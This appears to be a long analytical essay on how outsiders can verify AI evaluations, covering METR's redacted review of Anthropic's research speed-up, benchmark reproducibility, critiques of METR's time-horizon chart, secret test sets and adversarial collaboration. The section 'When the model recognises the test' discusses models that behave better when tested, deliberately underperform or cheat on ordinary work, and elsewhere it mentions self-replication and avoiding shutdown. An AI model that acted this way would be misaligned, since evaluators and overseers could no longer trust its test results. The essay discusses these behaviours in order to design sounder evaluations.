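METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025.

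| Basis for the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been a surprise |

The main estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not about which models to include. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. The figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR disclosed that its team was not unanimous, which is the kind of disagreement the open letter wants evaluators to report.

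METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average, but METR gave this little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait a week for the result.

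Readers can see only part of the evidence for this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR disclosed this at the top of its report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

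A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the missing evidence. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide it and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. In the same letter, White called METR's findings serious and used them to explain why Anthropic wants the industry to slow down and favours a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic can properly quote METR's conclusion, which METR reached independently, but a legislator might reasonably hesitate to base a law on evidence that the company proposing it will not show.

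### A veto and a redaction right

On October 20, METR published a review of another section of Anthropic's August risk report, which covered the danger that Anthropic's models might act against human wishes when the stakes were high. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it allowed some severe criticism through. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

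Under the November terms, Anthropic could remove METR's evidence, but METR could still tell readers that something important was missing. A veto is more dangerous because it can also hide the conclusion. Anthropic deserves credit for not using its veto in October, but readers still cannot tell whether METR softened a sentence to avoid one. That worry is natural after METR's admission in the Hugging Face report.

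### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything it shows to evaluators because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold a recipe for a pathogen or an unpatched software flaw, but it has little bearing on a graph of staff numbers.

The commercial reason for redaction is stronger than it first appears. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a serious concern for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. But a developer could make the same argument for redacting almost anything interesting, and nobody outside the company can test whether a given redacted detail would have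 helped a rival.

Developers can also raise concerns about the evaluators' own security. In August METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March attackers stole a key to METR's account for using public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they saw nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. The risk of such attacks is a sensible reason to have evaluators work on the developer's own machines, as they do in OpenAI's pilots, but it doesn't justify leaving a finding out of the published report once both sides have checked it for secrets.

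### The case for public evidence

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, has made the fullest argument on the other side in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are too vague to verify or refute. She therefore thinks evaluators should spend less effort on certifying claims and more on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

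Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by contrast, builds each assessment around confirming or refuting a developer's safety claims. The two approaches may be easier to reconcile than they look. At OpenAI, Apollo will test claims such as "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use", which is much more definite than the claims Cotra complains about, because a single well-documented attempt would refute it. If Apollo finds no attempts, though, readers will want to know how many records it searched and how, which is the evidence Cotra wants published.

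Cotra sees three benefits in openness. First, companies could learn from each other's safety work. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so their researchers rely on one another's papers and system cards, which rarely contain enough detail to copy anything. Second, independent scientists could help set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but stand to gain much less than company employees from moving fast. Third, people could evaluate the evaluators, because they can't tell from a one-line verdict whether the investigator was careful or overly friendly.

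The first benefit conflicts with Anthropic's objection, because Anthropic wants to remove detail that lets a rival copy a method. How much that matters depends on the method, since copying a better system for monitoring AI agents makes a rival safer, whereas copying a faster way of doing research speeds up the rival's own work. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest in a study like METR's of Anthropic, where the evidence of acceleration may also help rivals achieve it. It is much weaker for an incident investigation. Cotra says that anyone who reads METR's Hugging Face report carefully can interpret it about as well as she can, although METR did not publish its prompts or code.

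The last of Cotra's benefits matters most to a sceptical public, and it does not require publishing every detail. Developers could give a specific reason for each redaction instead of one reason for all of them. They could also agree to a date on which redactions lapse. If Anthropic really is making two years' progress in one, many of its current research secrets should lose their value quickly, and lifting redactions after a year or so might do it little harm.

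### What a verdict without its evidence is worth

When a developer redacts a finished report, readers find it harder to check the evaluator's conclusion, which still rests on the full evidence. They have to rely on what they know of the evaluator's competence and honesty, so a sceptic who doubted METR in October has little new reason to trust it in November.

But the redactions affect some findings more than others. Without any of METR's hidden evidence, readers would still have a published analysis that puts the acceleration between 1.1 and 2.9 times. METR's judgement of about two, with 1.3 or 3 quite possible, is only slightly more precise. Outsiders can examine much less evidence for the claim that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the question. A sceptic could provisionally accept the estimate of the acceleration and leave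 open how much of it is due to AI.

News coverage tends to omit such distinctions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the result as development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, with no mention there of well-specified tasks or the range.

METR's reviews also give some idea of what redacted material tends to contain. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In the October review, examples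 missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Two cases from one company do not establish a rule, but they suggest reading a developer's public summary as the favourable end of what it knows.

An earlier review offers a useful model for handling this. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much anyway. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An updated version of the review had a gap, since METR did not consider whether Anthropic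 was right to leave its non-public evidence out of the report.

METR could give two such verdicts for every major finding in a redacted report, one based on what the public can see and one based on everything METR saw. If both were "about twice as fast", readers would not need to worry much about the redactions. If the verdict based on public information were "we cannot tell", readers would know they were taking the finding almost entirely on trust.

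## Can an outsider repeat the result?

Readers don't have to trust an evaluator nearly as much if someone else can get the same result, but people mean at least three different things by "getting the same result".

An outsider might rerun the evaluator's code, either on the saved results or on the model itself. If the number comes out the same, the evaluator calculated it correctly, but the rerun will repeat any flaw in the test. They might instead give the model the same tasks with new prompts and tools, which shows whether the result depended on one team's choices. Or they might test the conclusion by another method. For instance, they could check a claim that a model can do a day's programming against records of the work engineers hand over to it.

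| Check | What the evaluator must publish | What the check can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same code | Exact model version, tasks, prompts, tools, number of attempts, token budget (how much text the model may process), scoring code and exclusions; transcripts are enough to redo the scoring alone | Bugs, slips in the statistics, undisclosed exclusions |
| Repeat the test with a new setup | Exact model version, tasks, scoring rules and exclusions, plus the original prompts, tools, attempts and token budget to help explain any difference | A result that depends on one team's setup |
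| Reach the conclusion by another method | A claim precise enough to test in another way, the model version, and transcripts that show what success looked like | A test that measures the wrong thing |

The first two checks usually require access to the model as well as the documents. If a developer has withdrawn a model or never released it, outsiders can only recalculate the result from the transcripts. Even that may be impossible if the developer redacts the evidence, as Anthropic did with much of what METR saw in the autumn.

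### How much can chance explain?

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks. Those tasks are a sample of those the evaluator could have set, and a different sample might have been easier or harder. The standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100, or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 60% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 50% to 70%.

Now a second evaluator draws 100 different tasks of the same kind. Both samples vary, so the standard error of the difference between the two scores is 6.9 points. The scores will differ by 10 points or more about one time in six, even if both evaluators do everything right. A sceptic who sees one report of 60% and another of 70% has no reason yet to accuse either evaluator of a mistake. To shrink the interval to 2 points either way, an evaluator would need about 2,300 tasks.

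Two evaluators who use the same 100 tasks will agree more closely than two who use different tasks, because only the model's inconsistency can make their scores differ. Suppose the model always passes 45 of the tasks, never passes 25, and passes the other 30 half the time. If each evaluator runs every task once, their scores will usually be within 8 points of each other. With ten attempts per task, they will usually be within 2 or 3 points. This closer agreement is little evidence of how the model would do on tasks that neither evaluator tried. If a score is used to estimate the model's ability on this kind of task in general, making ten attempts per task instead of one narrows the interval only from 9.6 points either way to 8.1.

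Real models behave rather like this. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An evaluator with money for 1,000 runs will therefore usually learn more from running 1,000 tasks once each than from running 100 tasks ten times each, although writing 1,000 good tasks costs much more.

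### The same test with a different setup

Developers have often changed how they run SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that was for a time the usual measure of programming skill. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the problems and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 and removed the tool. It averaged Opus 4.5's score over 5 attempts and Opus 4.6's over 25, and turned on reasoning for Opus 4.6. OpenAI used only 477 problems and averaged over 4 attempts. Google averaged Gemini 3's score over 10 attempts.

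People still compare these scores directly. Even with nothing else changed, a model that scored 80% on OpenAI's 477 problems might score anywhere from 76% to 81% on the full 500. Averaging over more attempts mainly makes a score steadier, but new tools or a longer reasoning budget can change what the model is able to do.

Counting attempts differently can change the score a great deal. Some evaluators count a task as passed if any of several attempts succeeds. With five attempts per task, the model in the example above would score 74% under that rule instead of 60%. Both numbers would be correct, but a reader who didn't know the rule might think the model had improved.

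The choice of setup can decide which model looks better. Suppose one model scores 70% on a standard setup and 95% on a setup adapted for it, while a rival scores 80% on the standard setup and has no adapted score. The rival is ahead on the standard setup, but the first model is ahead if readers compare each model's best published score.

A standard setup is fairer for ranking models, but an adapted one is usually better for judging danger, because anyone who wants to misuse a model will also adapt their tools to it. Evaluators should publish both scores where they can. If they can run only one setup, they should at least say how much work they put into *elicitation*, meaning the prompting, tooling and tuning that bring out a model's full ability. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or too little elicitation.

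### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known chart is a good test case because METR publishes a lot about it and many people have tried to find flaws in it. The chart plots each model's *time horizon*, a measure METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR found that this time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

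METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which takes at least a week or two for each model:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
2. Staff choose the model's tools and fix spurious failures on a small set of development tasks.
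3. The model attempts each task in a separate, larger set six times.
4. Software and staff look for runs in which the model cheated, and several people review the suspicious ones.
5. METR fits a curve to the results.

The curve gives the chance that a model completes a task of length *t* as 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β). When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In March 2026 METR's estimate of *h* for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. But the curve was shallow, so the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time was only a little over an hour.

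METR publishes its analysis code and raw results, so anyone can redo the calculation. But it has published the prompts and solutions for only 34 of 228 tasks, or about 15%, so outsiders can run only that part of the test themselves.

### What the critics found

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the data on human times is too poor for the chart to be saved. METR recruited the testers mostly through its employees' professional networks, and Witkin calculates that each task had only about three successful attempts. The testers earned $50 to $100 an hour, so slow work paid more, although they could also earn bonuses for speed. When METR compared the testers with engineers who maintained the software, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin also points out that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exactly known.

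METR usually argues that the trend in time horizons matters more than their level. If every recorded human time were five times too long, correcting them would shrink every model's horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. Witkin replies that the error may vary by task, because an expert might finish a long task in a fraction of the recorded time but couldn't finish a short one much faster.

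This is a good reply, but we can estimate the damage from wrong task times. Suppose measured horizons rose from one minute to ten hours, which is 9.2 doublings. If the times for one-minute tasks are right and those for ten-hour tasks are five times too long, the true rise is only 6.9 doublings, and each took a third longer than the chart shows. If the long tasks' times are 18 times too long, each doubling took about 80% longer. That would matter a lot to anyone forecasting when AI will gain some ability, but the growth would still be very fast.

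ErnestScribbler (2026), an outsider, has since tried several versions of this on METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and published the code. The analysis carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual gap between testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. So the errors can make models look better or worse than they are.

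ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger testers to harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. If it had, the estimated doubling time could change, so METR should release what data it can.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reproduced the chart from the public data and then fitted a more flexible curve. They found that for tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, the time taken barely predicts how hard the task is for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's. They did not challenge the exponential trend.

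The same paper shows why repeated runs add so little information. METR's curve implies that if every run were independent, about 60% of sets of runs by one model on one task would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%.

METR has made some of the sharpest criticisms itself. In January one of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), complained that people overstate the chart's precision. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Another researcher at METR (2026) then tested how far the results depended on choices in the analysis. In one experiment, changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered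 results were strictly better. The formula predicts almost no failures on easy tasks, so a few of them flatten the curve and move the 50% point to longer tasks.

This happens mainly to the best models, because the test has too few long tasks to estimate the far end of their curves precisely. Reasonable alternative curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, but the lower values were usually still within METR's wide intervals.

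### What METR changed

METR enlarged the test from about 170 tasks to 228 in early 2026. Correcting a mistake in the fitting code on March 3 lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The code had penalized steep curves, which made the strongest models look better and the weakest look worse. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new and harder tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on the newly added tasks that require judgement than on coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful.

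These new tasks address the complaint that the old ones were too tidy, but they're harder for an outsider to check. Anyone can rerun a program that marks an answer right or wrong. But if METR's staff decide whether an evaluation is useful, a sceptic needs to see the answers and the marking guide, and preferably have other experts mark the same answers without knowing METR's verdict.

### Does another method agree?

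Most of these disputes concern METR's calculation, but *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses evidence from work outside the test. It compares extrapolations of METR's horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Those extrapolations use another benchmark index to estimate what METR would have found, so the gap isn't a failed replication of a METR measurement. The companies' figures also come from everyday work, where an engineer may know the project well and the goal may be vague. METR had already warned that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. Naam's comparison undermines the inference from "this model has a 20-hour time horizon" to "this model can replace 20 hours of an engineer's work".

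The evidence on other kinds of task is also mixed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same approach to mathematics, computer use and self-driving, among others. It found similar exponential trends but very different levels, with horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. In a comment on Transformer, Witkin objected that many of those benchmarks share the original's faults, and that some of the human times were guesses. That makes the agreement between the trends weaker evidence, because two methods support each other only to the extent that they could have gone wrong separately.

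Together, the checks support METR's claim of rapid exponential growth on well-specified software tasks better than they support its horizon estimate for any one model. Readers have good reason not to accept that Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon. But anyone who concludes from Witkin's criticisms that the chart contains no information has to explain why the doubling time barely changes when outsiders change the analysis.

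### Why evaluators keep their questions secret

If METR published all its tasks, everyone could repeat its test, but the test would soon stop working. Models learn from text on the internet, so a published question and its answer can end up in the training data. A model that has memorised the answer will pass every time, and every laboratory that repeats the test will get the same misleading result.

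Witkin estimated that a third of the main group of tasks in METR's original test had public solutions. METR's count for the later version is lower, at 28 of 157. When METR recalculated the horizons with only private tasks, most changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of that drop came from a few public research tasks that it did much better on than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. That seems plausible, since the model is good at similar tasks elsewhere, but an outsider can't check what Anthropic trained on.

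Comparing scores on public and private tasks is a sensible test for leaks, but a weak one when there are few tasks. With 34 public tasks, 194 private ones and a pass rate of around 60%, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 18 points, so a moderate leak could easily go unnoticed.

Excluding every public task makes the result less precise. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* reanalysed the chart using only fully private tasks, and a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* calculated that this made the error bars on the trend 6.9 times larger. The private tasks were better protected, but there were too few of them, and all were too hard for models older than GPT-4.

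Tests of dangerous abilities can't be public for a different reason, which is that detailed questions and answers about making a pathogen would help the people the test was meant to guard against. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Canadian institute's answer, which is to be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method but to withhold hazardous questions and ways around a model's safeguards.

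### Ways to check a secret test

A *held-out test set* keeps the questions from developers, which protects the score, but readers must then trust the evaluator about the quality of the questions. The set must also be out of the developer's reach, and FrontierMath's was not. Running a test can expose the questions too, because they pass through the computers of whoever hosts the model. When METR tests open models, it therefore looks for hosts that promise to keep no data. Evaluators could also publish a random sample of questions and replace those with new ones, so that readers can judge the quality without seeing the whole set. If the evaluator chose the sample, sceptics would reasonably suspect it of picking the best questions.

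A *hash commitment* lets outsiders check whether an evaluator changed the test after seeing the results. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. The evaluator puts the questions, scoring rules and exclusions into a file, adds random text so that nobody can guess the contents, and publishes the string before testing begins. Once the evaluator releases the file, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the file hasn't changed.

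Committing to a test by publishing its hash takes little effort and evaluators should do it routinely, but it proves less than it may seem to. The hash doesn't show that the test is any good. An evaluator could also commit to ten tests and reveal only the one with the most convenient result, so it should publish a numbered list of its commitments and account for each of them. If the test is too hazardous ever to release, the public can't check the hash at all.

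A trusted second laboratory could repeat the result by confirming that the secret file matches the published string, running the test with its own setup, and publishing its score without the questions. Ideally it would do this before seeing the first evaluator's result, because people tend to look harder for bugs when a number surprises them. The drawbacks are that another organisation would hold dangerous material, the developer would have to grant access twice, and the two laboratories might share funders and friends. Somebody other than the first evaluator should pick the second laboratory, perhaps from an accredited list.

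Reporting standards require less and are easier to adopt. STREAM, proposed in 2025, lists what developers should disclose about their tests for chemical and biological dangers, including what a test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected decisions. A checklist like this makes omissions easy to spot, but a developer could complete it accurately and still have run a poor test that nobody else can repeat.

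### What the government institutes recommend

A network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union comes closest to a set of trusted second laboratories. Its members have run joint tests, in which several institutes examine the same model and compare their methods. The first, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had released that model for download, so the institutes didn't have to rely on the developer to give each of them the same version, as they would with an unreleased model.

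In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Best Practice*, its first guidance for outside evaluators. It recommends that they keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and record the model version, the company hosting it, the version of the test code, the prompts and the settings. The host matters because the same model can have materially different abilities when different companies run it. Answers can also vary between runs, even with the randomness setting at zero.

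In its guidance, the network also warns evaluators not to tune their prompts on the questions they will report, calling this one of the "most common and consequential mistakes". It suggests looking at two to five questions by hand, using 70% to 80% of the set for tuning, and saving 20% to 30% for the final score. This prevents a real bias, but it can make the score much less precise. With 100 questions, only 20 to 30 would be left to report, and the interval around a 60% score would grow from about 10 points either way to about 20. The network says the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and a small test probably needs a different split or, better, more questions.

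Many of the field's current disputes fall outside the guidance. It covers automatically graded tests and leaves out tests of AI agents, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and the interpretation of results. METR's time horizon is a test of agents, and METR's risk assessments are mostly interpretation. The network plans to work on agents next.

### When the model recognises the test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. If it doesn't, evaluators can agree closely and all be wrong. Adding more questions won't help, because that only reduces errors that vary from one question to the next, and a model that behaves better in every test than it does elsewhere will produce the same error each time.

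Transluce found that models act more cautiously with people who appear to work for AI companies, which is a mild version of this problem. The problem matters most for claims about conduct, such as whether a model will deceive its users, but it can also spoil a test of ability if the model deliberately does badly.

A model's written reasoning used to give evaluators some warning, because it might include a remark that the model seemed to be in a test. The network still tells evaluators to report such remarks, but adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that there is no settled way yet to measure this. Newer models no longer show the signs that Transluce saw in older ones, so a transcript without such remarks is now weaker evidence that the model did not recognise the test.

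The best available check is to vary the clues that could tell a model it is being tested. An evaluator can give the model the same tasks with different apparent users and surroundings, as Transluce did, and publish the difference in results along with the score. A second laboratory should then use its own disguises instead of copying the first one's. Small effects are hard to detect this way, since distinguishing a three-point gap from chance would take roughly 2,000 tasks in each condition. If the model recognises the test under every disguise, the results will show no gap.

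An embedded evaluator can also compare the test transcripts with a random sample of the model's ordinary work inside the company. If a model cheats on 1% of its ordinary tasks and never in a test, repeating the test won't reveal the cheating, but the evaluator has a good chance of finding an example in a few hundred records of ordinary work.

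## Does letting sceptics take part in the testing win them over?

Anyone who repeats a published test has to accept the evaluator's choice of what to test, and that choice is often what sceptics object to. Some researchers therefore involve their critics earlier. In *adversarial participation*, people who doubt a result, or would be happy to see it fail, get a defined part in producing or checking it. There are four main forms:

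- **Adversarial collaboration.** Opponents agree on the test before anyone runs it. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe this as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. Ideally they also write down what each possible result would mean.
- **Open contest.** Anyone may attack a system, and the organiser often pays for attacks that work.
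- **Reanalysis.** Critics rework the data with their own methods.
- **Published dissent.** Critics who have seen the evidence print their disagreement beside the main finding.

Political psychologists have used the first form on a dispute about whether ideology is linked to rigid beliefs. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies with 6,181 participants in total. The collaborators preregistered both, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance.

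### A promise to accept the result

In 2009 somebody leaked emails between climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley, began to doubt climate scientists' temperature records. He and his daughter Elizabeth founded the Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature project to rebuild the record from raw data. Muller (2012) explained in *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic* how the team tested the main objections.

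| Sceptics' objection | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Growing cities heat nearby weather stations | Repeated the analysis with rural stations only |
| Earlier groups selected fewer than 20% of the available stations | Used nearly all of them |
| Many stations are badly sited | Analysed good and poor stations separately |
| Scientists adjusted the data by hand | Automated the whole analysis |

None of these problems had much effect on the result. Land temperatures had risen by about 2.5°F in 250 years, much as earlier groups had said, and Muller later concluded that humans were almost entirely responsible. The project had accepted $150,000 from the Charles G. Koch Foundation, whose founder made his fortune partly in oil, so it was hard to accuse the project of telling its donors what they wanted to hear.

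The story of Muller's conversion somewhat overstates how sceptical he had been. Donald (2012) pointed out in *The BEST is yet to come* that Muller's 2009 book had not questioned the fundamentals of climate science, and he told her that "if anything, I was agnostic". The project changed the mind of someone who doubted the data and was willing to be persuaded.

Anthony Watts, who ran a popular sceptical blog, was harder to win over. He had long argued that badly sited stations distorted the record. According to Carbon Brief's *Sceptics make BEST U-turn as study indicates warming* (2011), he visited the team, helped it choose stations, and wrote that he was "prepared to accept whatever result they produce". Skeptical Science dates that promise to March 6, 2011. At the end of the month Muller told a congressional committee that early results showed much the same warming as earlier analyses had,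 and Watts turned against the project.

Watts had one fair complaint, that the team was seeking publicity before peer review. A government climate scientist made the same complaint. But that was no reason to reject the later, fuller results. In 2012 Watts released a draft paper that classified the stations by a different criterion and argued that poor siting had doubled the apparent warming in the United States.

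His promise was generous but vague. It did not specify which stations would count as good, or how small the difference between good and poor stations had to be before he would drop the objection. A written agreement on both points would have made it obvious that he was changing his criteria, though it might not have persuaded him.

Judith Curry, a climate scientist on the team, accepted its finding on temperatures but rejected its finding on causes. Curry (2011), in *Berkeley Surface Temperatures*, thought the temperature study "was conducted very well". The next year she declined to co-author the paper on causes and said she saw no justification for its argument. That argument relied mainly on how closely the temperature curve matched the carbon dioxide record, and Muller conceded that the match was not proof. A former climate scientist on the mainstream side also complained about the paper.

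AI evaluators should expect the same split between measurements and judgements. If they publish the two separately, a sceptic who helped with the testing can endorse the score without endorsing the judgements.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on AI risk itself in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were not. Most of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The two groups read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for *cruxes*, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, report these medians:

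| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap narrowed by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group moved, and many participants did not attribute their change of view to the arguments. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of discussion in an earlier and larger tournament, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either side.

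Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain their disagreement. The sceptics expected powerful AI by 2100 about as confidently as the concerned group did, but thought it would take far longer to surpass people in everything that matters. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

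These disputes reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals when humans arrived, and put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

To raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.12% to 20%, the sceptics would have needed to see evidence about 200 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not. Conversation was unlikely to provide evidence that strong, and so is any single evaluation. One of the best cruxes the participants found was expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap when it is settled in 2030.

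The search for cruxes was still useful because it got both sides to say in advance which findings they would take seriously, something an evaluator can rarely get its critics to do. One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics, who were not persuaded by theory, said such a demonstration would make them more worried. The concerned group said they would worry less if 2030 arrived without one.

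The study is limited because it had only twenty-two participants and because staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, helped to find the concerned ones. The subtitle of the peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), includes the phrase "the limits of adversarial collaboration". That description seems right if the goal is agreement.

### One agency's success and failure

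Cryptographers rely on opponents more than almost any other profession, because people usually trust a cipher only after many capable people have tried and failed to break it. NIST, the American standards agency, has had both successes and bad failures in organising this kind of testing.

In 1997 NIST announced that it wanted a new encryption standard. It accepted 15 candidate designs the next year, asked cryptographers around the world to analyse them, and cut the list to five (NIST, 2001). After more public analysis it chose Rijndael, by two Belgian cryptographers, and published its reasons. By 2020 NIST had validated more than 5,700 implementations of the resulting standard, AES. Each competing team had a strong motive to find flaws in its rivals' work, and anyone could check whether an attack succeeded.

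A later contest, to find encryption that quantum computers could not break, began with 69 submissions. According to Schneier's *NIST's Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Competition*, attacks eliminated 25 in the first round and eight of the 26 left in the second. Just before the final selection, researchers showed that an ordinary laptop could break Rainbow, one of the most popular finalists, in a little over two days. SIKE survived three rounds, and NIST advanced it to a fourth in its *Third Round Status Report*. Two researchers broke it within weeks. Surviving an open contest is good evidence that a design is strong, but how good depends on how long and how hard people have attacked it.

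Dual_EC_DRBG, the failure, generated the unpredictable numbers that computers use to make encryption keys. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, supplied the design. The generator has a secret number *s* and two fixed public points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. At each step it outputs most of the digits of one coordinate of *sQ* and derives its next secret number from *sP*.

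Whoever chose the points has a *trapdoor*, a hidden way into the generator, if they know a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. They can reconstruct *sQ* from the output with a little guesswork and multiply it by *d*. The result is *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, which gives them the next secret number and everything the generator will produce afterwards.

Outside researchers noticed this possibility in 2005, while the standard was still a draft. In 2006 others showed that the output was not properly random. Discarding more digits would have fixed that flaw and also made the trapdoor impractical to use. NIST kept the design anyway. It told users how to generate their own points, but recommended the NSA's and required them in any product seeking NIST certification.

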